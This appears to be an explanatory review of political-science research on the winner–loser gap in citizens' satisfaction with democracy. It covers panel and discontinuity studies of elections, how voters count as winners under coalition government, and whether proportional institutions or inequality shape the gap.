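Leaders can make a small minority dangerous by telling their supporters that the winners have no right to govern, and by using whatever offices they still hold. *Does Electoral Defeat Erode Attitudes Toward Democracy Among Politicians?* distinguishes a politician's own defeat from their party's defeat. Cruz (2026) points out that legislators who keep their seats when their party loses power can still vote on laws and may spread dissatisfaction among the public. Studies of ordinary voters leave these politicians out almost entirely, although a few hundred legislators can obstruct a transfer of power more effectively than millions of dissatisfied citizens.

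Dissatisfaction could also harm democracy without anyone refusing to accept an election. Dawson cites research finding that people who are less satisfied with democracy are more likely to support populist and radical right parties, some of which challenge democratic institutions once in office. Losers who obey every law may then vote for a party that weakens the rules. Supporting such parties could also make people less satisfied, since the parties tell their supporters that the system is failing them. Still, this possible harm is probably the best reason for sceptics not to dismiss the gap, because it requires only that dissatisfied people vote.

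### Measuring consent directly

A better measure would follow from the definition of consent, which has three parts. Each of these calls for its own question, and researchers can compare the answers with what people and parties do:

| Part of consent | Question for losers | Behavior to record |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the result | Should the winners take office, even though you voted against them? | Leaders' concessions; protests to stop the transfer of power |
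| Recognizing the right to govern | Does the government have the right to carry out its program? | Opposition boycotts of parliament |
| Abiding by policies | Would you obey a lawful decision that you strongly opposed? | Refusal to pay taxes or follow new laws |

Interviewers in Canada asked a version of the second question after the 1988 election, but only about the free trade agreement. It would therefore help to ask separately about the winner taking office and about carrying out its program. Respondents should also rate how much they like the result, to show whether those who call it unacceptable are expressing more than disappointment.

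Asking people the same questions before and after the election would show whether they change their standards after losing. Researchers can test winners by asking about cases where the rules work against their side, such as whether their government should obey a court that has blocked a policy they want. Surveys large enough to study the few people who would use force are expensive, so researchers also need records of violence and of what defeated leaders tell their supporters.

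## Whether winning itself changes satisfaction

Most evidence for the winner–loser gap comes from surveying people once, after an election. Researchers cannot tell from such a survey whether the result made winners more satisfied, because winners may have been more satisfied before anyone voted. Supporters of a re-elected government, for example, already had their party in office before the election and had seen it carry out policies they liked. People who are content with the economy may also be more likely to vote for whoever is in office. To measure the effect of winning, researchers need to know how satisfied both groups were before the election.

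### Subtracting the earlier gap

Suppose that a panel survey asks the same voters how satisfied they are shortly before and shortly after an election, with these results:

| Invented data | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Losers | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.13 | +0.08 |

An interviewer who came only after the election would find a gap of 13 points on a 100-point scale. But 5 of those points already existed before the vote, so only 8 arose after it. Researchers call this calculation a difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one group's change from the other's:

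change in the gap = (0.60 − 0.55) − (0.47 − 0.50) = 0.08

It is harder to tell how much of this comes from winning and how much from losing, because elections tend to raise satisfaction on both sides. In 15 European surveys that happened to be under way when a country voted, satisfaction jumped by about 0.23 points on a 0-to-10 scale on election day, before any new government had formed. A rise shared by both groups doesn't alter the gap between them, but it is included in each group's measured change. If a general rise of 4 points on the 100-point scale had lifted everyone in the invented example, winning would have added only 1 point and losing would have subtracted 7.

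The calculation also assumes that winners' and losers' satisfaction would have changed by the same amount without the election result. A scandal late in the campaign that angered only one side would violate that assumption.

Subtracting the earlier gap can also hide part of the effect. If the winners were already in office, some of the first 5 points may come from their previous victory, so the remaining 8 show only what another victory adds. If the government changes hands, the future losers are usually the more satisfied group before the election. Had the future winners started at 0.50 and the future losers at 0.55, the same final gap of 13 points would reflect a change of 18.

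### Interviewing the same voters twice

*Winning, Losing and Satisfaction with Democracy* (Blais and Gélineau, 2007) uses a panel survey from the 1997 Canadian federal election, in which the governing Liberals kept power with 155 of 301 seats. Interviewers questioned 3,949 people during the campaign and 3,170 of them again afterward. The eventual winners were already more satisfied before the election. Satisfaction then rose among winners, losers and non-voters.

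To isolate the effect of the result, Blais and Gélineau included each person's earlier answer in the regression. In simplified form:

satisfaction after = α + ρ × satisfaction before + β × winner + error

Here ρ measures how strongly the first answer predicts the second, and β compares a winner with a loser who was equally satisfied during the campaign. Their full model distinguished winning nationally from winning in the voter's own district. Winning still made a difference after they accounted for earlier satisfaction. The predicted probability of being satisfied was 79% for people who had won at at least one level, 74% for non-voters and 71% for people who had lost at both.

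A local victory mattered about as much for satisfaction as a national one, which surprised Blais and Gélineau, since one district rarely determines who governs. Attachment to the Liberals stopped predicting satisfaction once the model included winning. This suggests that Liberal supporters became more satisfied because they had won, rather than because they were generally biased toward the governing party. About a fifth of the original respondents did not take part in the second interview. If disappointed losers were especially likely to refuse, the panel would overstate losers' satisfaction.

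*Differentiating winners* used a panel covering the 2010 election in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, where satisfaction also increased. Bäckström suggests, based on the Canadian and German studies, that the gap may come mainly from winners becoming more satisfied. The 2012 Dutch election fits this pattern. Loveless's *When You Win, Nothing Hurts* (2021) reports that van der Meer and Steenvoorden's 2018 panel study found much the same as in Canada: winners were more satisfied before the election and then gained more than losers did. Esaiasson (2011) found that satisfaction rose after a handful of elections in developed democracies. In several studies, including his, even losers generally stayed as satisfied as before or became more so.

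Losers may become more satisfied because taking part in an election is satisfying in itself. Kostelka and Blais (2018), in *The Chicken and Egg Question*, analyzed 24 panel studies and concluded that voting affects satisfaction, and that the size of the effect depends on the type of election, the electoral system and the outcome. But taking part cannot be the whole explanation, since Canadians who did not vote also became more satisfied.

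Some losers become less satisfied after an election. Janssen found this in Britain in 2015 and 2019, and Hansen, Klemmensen and Serritzlew concluded in 2019 that losers' satisfaction falls more than winners' rises. But losing does not always lower satisfaction from its pre-election level. The panels show more consistently that losers end up less satisfied, relative to winners, than they would have been had their party won.

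### The disputed American election of 2000

Voters who expect to win may become more satisfied before election day, and a panel that starts during the campaign would include that rise in its measure of the pre-election gap. Halliez and Thornton avoided this problem by studying the American presidential election of 2000, whose result remained uncertain for five weeks. Al Gore conceded to George W. Bush on December 13, the day after a Supreme Court ruling. By then, interviewers for the American National Election Studies had completed 94% of their post-election interviews.

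During the dispute over the 2000 election, about 87% of both Bush's and Gore's voters were satisfied with democracy. Halliez and Thornton compared these answers with those that some of the same people gave in 2002. Satisfaction had risen by 7.1 percentage points among Bush voters and fallen by 5.7 among Gore voters, opening a gap of nearly 13 points. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for differences in income, race and other characteristics.

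*Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy* objects that this is one unusual election, and that interviews two years apart cannot show what happened when voters learned the result. By 2002, people had also experienced Bush's policies and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Halliez and Thornton suspect that the attacks made the gap smaller, because winners and losers who felt "extremely good" when they saw the American flag were about equally satisfied. The 13 points are best understood as the combined effect of losing a disputed election and living under the winner for almost two years.

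### When the news arrives

Surveys that are under way when a result becomes known allow a much closer comparison. In a method called regression discontinuity, researchers fit one line to the answers given before the news and another to those given after it, then measure the jump between the two lines on the day of the news. The method requires that people interviewed just before and just after the news be otherwise similar, which is plausible if interviewers did not plan their visits around it.

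Bäckström applied the method to his 21 European elections, using the date each result was settled. In Italy in 2006, for example, about 24,000 of more than 38 million votes separated the two sides, and Silvio Berlusconi demanded a recount. Bäckström therefore used April 19, when the Supreme Court confirmed Romano Prodi's victory, instead of election night.

He found no immediate drop in satisfaction among losers, even those interested in politics. Satisfaction quickly rose among interested winners by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but this effect disappeared when he moved the date by as little as one day. The slower changes were larger. After a change of government, the old gap was still statistically significant over the first 30 days. Where the government won re-election, the usual gap persisted throughout.

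The gap in satisfaction between winners and losers grew more among people who followed little political news. Bäckström suggests that these people rely more on what politicians and friends tell them about the result, although he did not observe those conversations. He classified most respondents by the party they felt closest to when interviewed, so some of those counted as winners may have moved toward the new governing party only after it won. However, he found no sign that the proportions of winners and losers changed when the result became known.

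In many countries, voters know the election result for weeks before they know who will govern, so researchers can separate the effect of supporting a popular party from the effect of having that party in government. *Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy* searched 389 surveys from 57 countries for cases in which the next coalition was highly uncertain and became known during interviewing. Only Norway in 1997, the Netherlands in 2012 and Iceland in 2017 qualified.

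Winners' satisfaction did not rise when the coalition became known, and if anything it fell. Losers' satisfaction did not clearly change. Voters might have heard rumors early or missed the announcement, so the researchers also tested every date from 30 days before the announcement to 30 days after. Of 120 estimates, three were statistically significant in the expected direction, about as many as chance would produce. Nemčok also found in 2020 that satisfaction did not change immediately when elected governments took office.

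New Zealand's 2017 election gave a different result. The governing National Party came first but lacked a majority, and people expected it to form a coalition with a smaller party, New Zealand First. On October 19, New Zealand First announced that it had chosen Labour instead. Tomic and colleagues compared 1,019 people interviewed before the announcement with 789 interviewed after it, controlling for age, education, sex and political interest.

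Before the announcement, Labour and National voters were almost equally satisfied, at 3.56 and 3.54 on a 1-to-5 scale. Afterward, National voters' satisfaction was 0.304 points lower, while Labour voters' had not changed. Everyone already knew how many votes each party had won, so the parties' popularity cannot explain the drop.

In Chile, the same researchers used an online survey that was running when Gabriel Boric defeated José Antonio Kast in the presidential runoff of December 2021. The survey had no question about satisfaction with democracy, so they studied trust in the government. Trust rose by 0.631 points on a scale from 0 to 10 among Boric's voters and did not change among Kast's. This narrowed the gap between them, because Kast's voters had trusted the government more before the runoff. Boric did not take office until March 2022, so some respondents may have been rating the outgoing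 conservative government and others the one they expected. The Chilean case shows that an election result can raise political trust within weeks, but it is weak evidence about satisfaction with democracy.

### Why the results differ

Dividing each change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, allows comparison across the studies' different scales. The standard deviation on the European Social Survey's satisfaction scale is about 2.4, so the jump of 0.6 in Bäckström's study is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The drop among National voters was also about a quarter of a standard deviation.

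| News | Winners, in standard deviations | Losers, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Election result, 21 European elections | about +0.25, only among the politically interested | no clear change |
| Coalition in New Zealand | no clear change | about −0.25 |
| Coalitions in Norway, the Netherlands and Iceland | −0.32 (95% interval −0.61 to −0.02) | 0.04 (95% interval −0.29 to 0.36) |

The last two rows conflict less than they seem to. Winners' satisfaction did not rise in either, and the interval for losers in the three European countries is wide enough to include a drop as large as New Zealand's. The European study had a good chance of detecting a change of 0.25 among winners, but only a change of about 0.5 or more among losers. It is therefore much stronger evidence that entering government did not immediately raise winners' satisfaction than that exclusion from government left losers'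 satisfaction unchanged.

The events also differed. Under New Zealand's current electoral system, the party that came first had always been in government until then. National voters may have felt that they had won and then had the victory taken from them, which is worse than an ordinary defeat. Their reaction may therefore be a poor guide to how losers who never expected to govern would feel.

The timing of the interviews also matters. The New Zealand comparison includes everyone interviewed after the announcement, so it can pick up reactions that took days or weeks to develop. The European coalition study concentrates on the days closest to the news. If satisfaction changes as slowly as Bäckström found, that design will miss most of the effect. Slow change could also explain why two years of a Bush presidency produced a large gap while a single day's news usually produces little change.

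Some of the gap does not depend on entering government. In Iceland, winners were more than half a standard deviation more satisfied than losers after the coalition became known, although the announcement had produced no visible jump in satisfaction. Norway had no significant gap. Party size may be one reason for a gap that does not depend on entering government, since supporting a popular party shows voters that many other people share their views. It accounted for part of the gap in Tomic and colleagues' comparison of 35 elections.

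Winning does seem to change satisfaction, and the best evidence for this comes from the panels and the American study. But the moment of victory matters less than is usually assumed. The studies of particular days suggest that much of the effect develops later, as people hear what the result means and see their own side, or the other one, in power.

### How long the gap lasts

Loveless combined European Social Survey interviews with 161,489 people in 27 countries between 2002 and 2017, and counted the days between each interview and the previous election. Winners were still more satisfied than losers after more than 1,750 days, which is close to five years and longer than most parliamentary terms. The gap was 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.44 after he controlled for respondents' view of the economy and other characteristics. The lower figure may be an underestimate, because winning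 can make people think better of the economy. He found no significant change in the gap over time.

These figures compare different people at different points in the term, so they cannot show that any particular winner stayed satisfied. They also depend on respondents' memories. If disappointed government supporters wrongly recall voting for the opposition, the gap would look more durable than it is. Loveless expects such errors to be close to random, since other people wrongly claim to have voted for the winner. His data are also of little use for studying the first weeks after an election, because fewer than 1.3% of the interviews took place within 30 days of one.

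Other research has found similar results. Nemčok and Wass (2021) found that satisfaction was stable through the electoral cycle in 31 countries. Dahlberg and Linde (2017) used Swedish panel data to test whether losing causes lasting disappointment or the gap closes before the next election as voters begin to look ahead to it. According to Loveless, they found strong evidence that the gap lasts, and suggested that it reflects something deeper than reactions to individual elections.

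Loveless agrees, and thinks that such a durable gap challenges the idea that elections create it. That conclusion is too strong, because winning may keep people more satisfied for as long as their party governs. A change of government is a better test. If winners were simply more contented people, they would remain more satisfied after their party lost office. In Bäckström's surveys, the former winners remained more satisfied for a few weeks, and then the gap reversed.

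## Who counts as a winner under coalition government

Researchers can measure the effect of winning only if they sort voters correctly into winners and losers. That is easy when one party wins a majority and governs alone, but much harder in many multiparty systems. In Denmark in 2015, the Social Democrats won the most votes and gained seats, but lost office. The Liberals came third and lost 13 seats, yet formed a government alone. The usual rule counts people as winners if they voted for a governing party, so only the Liberals' voters, about a fifth of the total, were winners.

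In 2014 the Sweden Democrats, a radical right party, rose from 5.7% of the vote to almost 13% and won 14% of the seats, but stayed out of government. The usual rule counts their voters as losers, the same as people whose party had just collapsed. *Own party bias*, a study of the Danish election, argues that whether a voter counts as a winner depends on office or seats, whichever that voter considers more important.

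### Seven definitions applied to one election

Germany's 2013 federal election shows how much the choice of definition matters. The Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party won 41.5% of the vote, almost 8 points more than in 2009. They formed a "grand coalition" with their main rivals, the Social Democrats, who had come second with 25.7%, a gain of 2.7 points. The Left Party and the Greens won almost equal shares, and both lost votes and seats. The Free Democrats, a partner in the previous government, won no seats for the first time since the war. The AfD, in its first federal election, narrowly missed the 5% of votes needed to enter parliament.

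| A winner is someone whose party … | Winning parties in Germany, 2013 |
|---|---|
| entered the government | Christian Democrats, Social Democrats |
| leads the government | Christian Democrats |
| won the most votes | Christian Democrats |
| gained votes | Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, AfD |
| gained seats | Christian Democrats, Social Democrats |
| is in parliament | Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Left, Greens |
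| won, in the voter's own opinion | Christian Democrats, Left, AfD |

The last row lists each party that most of its own voters said had won. It is based on surveys in Lower Saxony and Bavaria that Plescia (2019) analyzed in *On the Subjectivity of the Experience of Victory*, and it excludes people who answered "don't know".

Under these definitions, Christian Democratic voters always count as winners and Free Democratic voters always count as losers, but everyone else's status varies. Sweden Democrat voters would be losers under the first three definitions and winners under the next three.

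### What makes voters say that their party won

Plescia used surveys from Austria, Canada, Germany and Spain that asked people before the election what they expected, and afterward whether their party had won or lost. A party's gains mattered more than its share of the vote. Each additional percentage point of the vote made its supporters 1.7 points more likely to say it had won, while each point gained since the previous election made them about 8 points more likely.

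In Austria's 2017 election, the Social Democrats came second with 26.9% of the vote, about the same share as before. When surveyed, more than half of their voters said that the party had neither won nor lost, or answered "don't know", and only 17% of the rest said that it had won. The Freedom Party finished just behind with 26%, but had gained about 5.5 points, and 99% of its voters said that it had won. Classifying every voter as a winner or a loser would hide the uncertainty among the Social Democrats' voters.

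Expectations also mattered. The same gain in votes was less likely to feel like a victory to people who had expected their party to do well. Low expectations may explain why 84% of AfD voters in Germany said their party had won, although it got only 4.7% of the vote and no seats. But expectations and results may not fully explain voters' answers. 64% of the Left Party's voters said it had won, compared with 8% of the Greens' voters, although the two parties did almost equally well. Plescia suggests that the Left Party's leading candidate, Gregor Gysi, contributed to this by presenting third place as a great success. That is plausible, but the surveys did not measure whether the party's voters had heard him say so.

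Canadian voters found the result clearer in 2015. Almost all Liberal voters said that their party had won, and almost all Conservative voters said that theirs had lost. Only 13% of Bloc Québécois voters thought that their party had won, even though it went from two seats to ten. Voters may give little weight to such a gain when another party governs alone.

Stiers, Daoust and Blais (2018) studied such judgments in Canada, Germany and Spain. According to Van der Meer and Kern's review of that study, having voted for the largest party was consistently the best predictor of saying that one's party had won. Gaining votes also mattered in Germany, gaining seats in Canada, and both in Spain. But *Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy* cites the same study as evidence that entering government matters most. These elections are a poor test of which interpretation is right,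 because the largest party entered government in all three countries. It also won at least 34% of the vote in each. The largest Dutch party in 2017 won only 21%, so coming first there may feel less like winning.

Voters may also rely on journalists to judge who won. In the three days after the 2019 European Parliament election, newspapers in 16 countries were more likely to call a party a winner if it had come first or gained votes. But they also favored parties with green and socially liberal views over moderate parties with similar results. Radical right parties did not benefit in the same way. Gattermann and Meyer argue in *Media framing effects on voter perceptions of election winners and losers* that such coverage affects which parties voters regard as winners. In *Who should govern*, Gattermann, Meyer and colleagues predict that people who see mostly positive coverage of a party's result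 will be more likely to accept that party as a legitimate party of government. If so, journalists could affect losers' consent even when everyone agrees on the vote count.

### What junior partners' voters gain

When a small party joins a coalition, its voters are on the winning side, even though the party often holds only a few ministries. Blais, Morin-Chassé and Singh (2017), in *Election outcomes, legislative representation, and satisfaction with democracy*, compared people's satisfaction with democracy immediately before and after elections. Satisfaction rose more among people whose party won more votes and more seats in parliament and in the cabinet.

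How much a party's cabinet seats raise its supporters' satisfaction with democracy seems to depend on whether the party leads the government. Blais, Morin-Chassé and Singh, quoted by van der Meer and Kern, report no statistical difference between supporters of a junior partner and supporters of an opposition party with seats in parliament. They conclude that "the two things that really matter" are whether one's party is in parliament and whether it controls the government. On this evidence, the usual rule is wrong to group a junior partner's voters with those of the prime minister's party, and to group voters whose opposition party has seats in parliament with those whose party has none.

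The number of seats matters as well. When two parties win the same share of the vote but different shares of the seats, the models predict a larger rise in satisfaction among voters of the party with more seats, according to *Voters who support under-represented parties are more likely to express dissatisfaction* (2015), a summary published by Democratic Audit. So voters object to a mismatch between votes and seats when it hurts their own party, but not when it helps.

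The partners' policies may explain why voters sometimes gain so little satisfaction when their party joins a coalition. Van der Meer and Kern describe a 2016 study in which Singh and Thornton found that winners with mixed feelings about the coalition were less likely to become more satisfied, whether or not they had voted for its largest party. Singh and Thornton suggest that parliamentary democracies may be best served by institutions that encourage one-party government, or at least coalitions of like-minded parties. Winners' satisfaction is a limited basis for such a strong recommendation, since losers might prefer a coalition that includes a party closer to them.

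Grand coalitions are a likely source of reluctant winners. Citing Campbell's 2015 article on political satisfaction under Germany's grand coalition, van der Meer and Kern point out that people may not see their party's entry into government as a victory if it lost seats or accepted a deal far from their own views. Someone who voted for the Social Democrats in 2013 to remove Angela Merkel in effect helped keep her in office when the party joined her coalition. The policy view would predict little satisfaction for such a voter.

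Some people vote for a party they like less than their favorite because it has a better chance of winning. According to Plescia, Singh found in 2014 that these voters were usually about as satisfied with democracy as losers, even when the party they chose won. Researchers therefore need to ask people which party they prefer as well as which one they voted for.

### Feeling like a winner and being satisfied

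If voters disagree with researchers about who won, it might seem best to let voters decide. *Are people more satisfied with democracy when they feel they won* tested what difference that would make, using seven national and regional elections in Canada, Germany and Spain. Of those who had voted for a governing party, 93% said that it had won. So did 16% of those who had voted for an opposition party. These are the average changes in satisfaction from before the election to after it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

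| Voter's opinion | Party in government | Party in opposition |
|---|---|---|
| My party won | +0.091 | +0.017 |
| My party lost | +0.052 | +0.015 |
| Don't know | +0.018 | +0.059 |

Among opposition voters, satisfaction rose almost exactly as little for those who thought their party had won as for those who thought it had lost. Among people who felt they had won, satisfaction rose by 0.074 more if their party was in government. Daoust, Plescia and Blais conclude that researchers should be cautious about the label "winner–loser gap", because feeling like a winner does not seem to produce the gap.

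The conclusion is more secure for one-party governments than for coalitions. Almost half of the respondents in the main analysis took part in the 2015 Canadian election, where feeling that one had won explained at most about a fifth of the effect of having one's party in government, based on the upper end of the 95% interval. In Lower Saxony's regional election, the estimate was 46%, but the interval, from −32% to 206%, is too wide to support any conclusion.

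In the study by Daoust and his coauthors, only the two German elections produced coalitions. They state that respondents knew who was in government in every election, and that separating major from junior partners does not change their conclusions. But the Social Democrats did not enter the federal government until December 2013, almost three months after the vote, and the surveys generally ended about two weeks after the vote. Respondents to the 2013 survey could at most have guessed that the party would join. The study is therefore weak evidence of how voters react when their party enters office as a junior partner.

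### Support parties, abstainers and divided power

Minority governments often rely on votes in parliament from parties that have no ministers. The Danish Liberals held only 34 of 179 seats in 2015, so they could not pass a law without such support. The Sweden Democrats took on this supporting role after the 2022 election by signing a detailed policy agreement with the government.

*Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy* counts voters of support parties as losers because their party has nobody in the cabinet. This rule is easy to apply but ignores policies the party may have won in return for its votes. The article also wrongly describes Geert Wilders's Freedom Party as supporting the Dutch cabinet formed after the 2012 election. The party had supported the previous cabinet and was in opposition to the new one. The article's rule counts the party's voters as losers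 either way, but a study that made the same error and counted voters of support parties as winners would have misclassified them.

Abstainers have no party that could win or lose. Calling them losers assumes that they opposed the government, but some may have stayed at home because they were content with any likely result. *Reassessing the winner-loser gap* leaves them out of its main analysis and finds that combining them with losers does not change its conclusions. *Are people more satisfied with democracy when they feel they won* treats them as a third category. A separate category is better because readers can then see whether abstainers resemble losers in that election.

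Presidential systems can also divide power. An American whose party wins the presidency but loses Congress is both a winner and a loser. When different parties control the two branches, "winner" can refer to either, so researchers should record the presidential and congressional results separately. Kostelka and Blais cite Anderson and LoTempio's *Winning, Losing and Political Trust in America* (2002) for the finding that winners become more trusting of government, which is a different measure from satisfaction with democracy.

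### How the definition changes the gap

In the seven-election data, the satisfaction gap between government and opposition voters widened by 0.069 after the elections. The gap between people who felt their party had won and those who felt it had lost widened by only 0.060, because a fifth of the people who felt like winners had voted for opposition parties, and their satisfaction hardly rose.

The difference can be larger when several parties share power. Suppose that satisfaction follows the pattern that Blais, Morin-Chassé and Singh found, with a junior partner's voters no more satisfied than opposition voters whose party has seats:

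| Invented data | Number of people | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Party leading the government | 35 | 0.65 |
| Junior partner | 15 | 0.55 |
| Opposition party in parliament | 40 | 0.55 |
| Party without seats | 10 | 0.45 |
| Abstainers | 20 | 0.45 |

If winners are the voters of every governing party, their mean is 0.62 and the other voters' mean is 0.53, a gap of 0.09. The same answers give other gaps under other rules:

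| Winners | Losers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Voters of all governing parties | All other voters | 0.09 |
| Voters of all governing parties | All other voters and abstainers | 0.11 |
| Voters of the leading party | All other voters | 0.12 |
| Voters of all parties in parliament | Voters of parties without seats | 0.14 |

The gap grows by more than half from the first row to the last, although nobody's satisfaction has changed. Coalitions are more common under proportional representation, so this problem also affects comparisons between electoral systems.

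Studies should still report the gap between voters of cabinet parties and other voters, because most earlier research uses it and readers need a common measure. They should also estimate the groups separately:

satisfaction = α + β₁ × leading party + β₂ × junior partner + β₃ × support party + β₄ × party without seats + β₅ × abstained + error

Here α is the mean among voters of opposition parties in parliament, and each β is the difference between another group's mean and α. In the invented data, which include no support party, β₁ is 0.10, β₂ is zero, and β₄ and β₅ are both −0.10. Adding terms for each party's vote share and for its gain or loss since the last election would help separate the effect of being in office from the effect of popularity. Vote share explained part of the gap in the 35-election study.

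A junior partner may have only a few dozen voters in a national survey, so researchers will usually have to combine several elections to estimate β₂ with any precision. They should publish how they classified every party and the dates of the interviews and of the government's formation. If a survey asks people whether their party won, researchers should analyze the answers separately instead of substituting them for the party's actual position.

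## Whether proportional and consensual systems narrow the gap

Lijphart's estimate that the winner–loser gap is more than 16 percentage points smaller in consensus democracies came from a single study of eleven countries. Researchers have since repeated the comparison in more countries and with better methods, but their results conflict. Van der Meer and Kern reviewed this work in 2019 and could reach no firm conclusion, especially about proportional elections. The evidence that broad coalitions narrow the gap is somewhat stronger.

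### Average satisfaction and the gap

Consensual institutions could raise citizens' average satisfaction with democracy or narrow the gap between winners and losers, and either effect can occur without the other.

Van der Meer and Kern cite 22 studies of average satisfaction with democracy or, in some cases, trust in political institutions. Fourteen found some advantage for consensual systems, although half of those found it only for certain institutions or attitudes. Six found no significant difference, and two found that people were more content under majoritarian rule. Many of these studies use the same surveys of the same countries, so they are not 22 independent tests. Van der Meer and Kern conclude that any benefit is modest, particularly compared with the effect of honest and impartial government.

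Far fewer studies have tested the gap. The review lists five that found a narrower gap under consensual institutions, but one of them is Lijphart's book, which took its figure from Anderson and Guillory. Of the other four, two (Anderson and Guillory, and Martini and Quaranta) used Lijphart's whole index or its executives-parties dimension. Results are mixed among studies that isolate the electoral system. Anderson and his coauthors found in 2005 that proportional elections reduced the effect of losing, but three later studies found either no such effect or one that disappeared when they accounted for another factor.

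### Broad coalitions compared with proportional elections

Consensual countries usually have both proportional elections and coalition government, so it is hard to tell which matters to losers. Bernauer and Vatter (2012), in *Can't get no satisfaction with the Westminster model?*, tried to separate them, using an updated version of Lijphart's index for 24 countries and second-wave CSES surveys.

They divided the institutions into two groups. One combines oversized cabinets, which include more parties than they need for a majority, and direct democracy, in which citizens vote on policies themselves. The other combines electoral rules, the party system, the organization of interest groups, and the balance of power between the executive and the legislature.

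Where cabinets were broad and citizens could vote on policies, people were more satisfied on average. The gap was also narrower, as in the 1997 study, because losers were more satisfied and winners less satisfied than elsewhere. Under the institutions in the second group, winners were less satisfied, but losers were no more satisfied than elsewhere. Van der Meer and Kern treat this result as not supporting electoral proportionality. That is fair if the purpose of power-sharing is to make losers more satisfied, but the gap was still narrower under these institutions because winners were less satisfied.

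The way researchers define winning may explain why cabinets seem to matter more than electoral rules. Proportional elections may give an opposition party more seats, but researchers usually still count its voters as losers because the party is not in government. Whether those voters later count as winners depends largely on coalition bargaining. Van der Meer and Kern therefore expect the government's composition to have more effect on a gap defined by office, and the electoral system to have more effect on a gap defined by seats in parliament.

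Broad coalitions also change who the losers are. When most large parties govern together, the voters left outside tend to support small or radical parties, so we would expect them to be unusually dissatisfied. Losers under broad coalitions were still more satisfied than losers elsewhere, which strengthens the finding. A more serious problem is that the two institutions in the first group occur together most clearly in Switzerland, which has a permanent broad coalition and frequent national referendums. With only 24 countries in the sample, Switzerland can have a large influence on the result, and it is also rich and well governed, which could itself raise satisfaction.

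Later research on direct democracy avoids part of this problem by comparing regions within countries. Leemann and Stadelmann-Steffen developed a measure of how much direct democracy regions offer and combined it with extensive survey data. In their 2021 article, *Satisfaction With Democracy: When Government by the People Brings Electoral Losers and Winners Together*, they conclude that direct democracy narrows the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers. Regions of one country share a national government and much of their history, so a difference between them is less likely to come from national wealth or culture. It may still come from whatever led some regions to adopt more direct democracy than others.

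### Inequality as a rival explanation

Voters have more at stake in an election when their country is more unequal, because there is more to redistribute. Poor voters whose party loses miss out on large transfers, while rich voters whose party loses may face much higher taxes. Han and Chang (2018) use this argument in *Economic Inequality Drives Electoral Winners and Losers’ Satisfaction with Democracy* to challenge the institutional explanation. They suspect that proportional systems appeared to have narrow gaps because many of them are in countries with low inequality.

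They tested the argument with CSES surveys of 76 elections in 43 countries between 2001 and 2011. They measured inequality after taxes with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has it all. For electoral systems, they used district magnitude, the number of seats each district fills. It ranges from 1 under first-past-the-post to 150 in the most proportional system they consider.

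The predicted gap grew by about 8 percentage points as the Gini coefficient rose from 25 to 50. Moving from the most proportional system to single-member districts widened the gap by only about 1.5 points.

An earlier version of the analysis, in Han (2016), in *Political Consequences of Economic Inequality*, shows how the institutional effect shrank. The statistical model expresses the effect of winning in log-odds, a scale on which zero means that winners and losers are equally satisfied. Before Han let the gap vary with inequality, the estimate was:

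effect of winning = 0.580 − 0.043 × ln(district magnitude)

The natural logarithm of 1 is 0 and that of 150 is about 5. The effect of winning therefore falls from 0.58 under first-past-the-post to about 0.36 in the most proportional system, a drop of more than a third. After he added inequality, the estimate was:

effect of winning = −0.364 + 0.028 × Gini − 0.016 × ln(district magnitude)

The same change of electoral system now lowers the effect of winning by only 0.08, which is not statistically significant. A rise in the Gini coefficient from 25 to 50 raises the effect by 0.70.

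This is good evidence against a large effect of electoral systems, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The last coefficient has a standard error of 0.010, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.036 to 0.004. The lower end is more than four-fifths the size of the original estimate.

Another difficulty is that the model holds inequality constant, which could hide part of the effect of proportional elections. Han cites research linking proportional representation to lower inequality. If proportional elections produce governments that redistribute more, and redistribution makes defeat less harmful, then proportional elections narrow the gap indirectly. The model also holds constant how close each voter is to the governing parties, although defenders of power-sharing expect a government closer to the losers to be one of its main benefits.

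Inequality may be a proxy for other factors, because very unequal democracies often have weaker courts and more corruption, which could also make defeat worse for the losers. Han's main model controls for corruption's effect on overall satisfaction, but not for its effect on the gap. Still, inequality predicted the gap much better than district magnitude did, and anyone who attributes narrow gaps to proportional elections has to explain that result.

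### Proportional rules outside Western Europe

Most of the evidence in favor of proportional elections comes from Western Europe. Farrer and Zingher tested whether it holds elsewhere, using regional barometer surveys that asked nearly the same question on a scale from 1 to 4. They found that proportional rules went with a narrower gap in two regions and a wider one in the other two:

| Region | Respondents | Countries | Gap in majoritarian systems | Gap in proportional systems |
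|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 38,567 | 12 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Asia | 20,227 | 8 | 0.18 (mixed systems) | −0.04 |
| Africa | 24,022 | 13 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Latin America | 106,949 | 17 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The negative figure for Asia means that losers were slightly more satisfied than winners, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The Asian sample had no fully majoritarian country, so the comparison there is with mixed systems. For Europe, the article's text gives gaps of 0.21 and 0.12, but its regression coefficients imply 0.31 and 0.16. By either pair of figures, proportional rules cut the gap by nearly half.

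Farrer and Zingher argue that proportional rules reassure losers only when people know roughly what to expect from politics. A seat in parliament is worth less to a party's voters if they cannot predict what the party will do with it. In an old democracy, voters know what each party stands for and which coalitions are likely, and they can be fairly confident that they will get another chance to win. In a new one, parties may appear and vanish between elections, or abandon their programs once in office, as several Latin American governments did in the 1990s.

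An analysis of European and non-European countries together tested whether the effect of electoral rules depended on how long each country had been a stable democracy. Losers were more satisfied under proportional rules only in countries with at least about 40 years of stable democracy. Most European countries in the study had reached that point, but few countries elsewhere had; exceptions included Costa Rica and Japan. Winners' satisfaction did not clearly depend on the electoral system, however long a country had been a stable democracy.

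Long-established democracies also tend to be richer and better governed. The combined analysis controlled for region and clientelism, the exchange of favors for votes, but not for national wealth, so the 40-year threshold may partly reflect prosperity.

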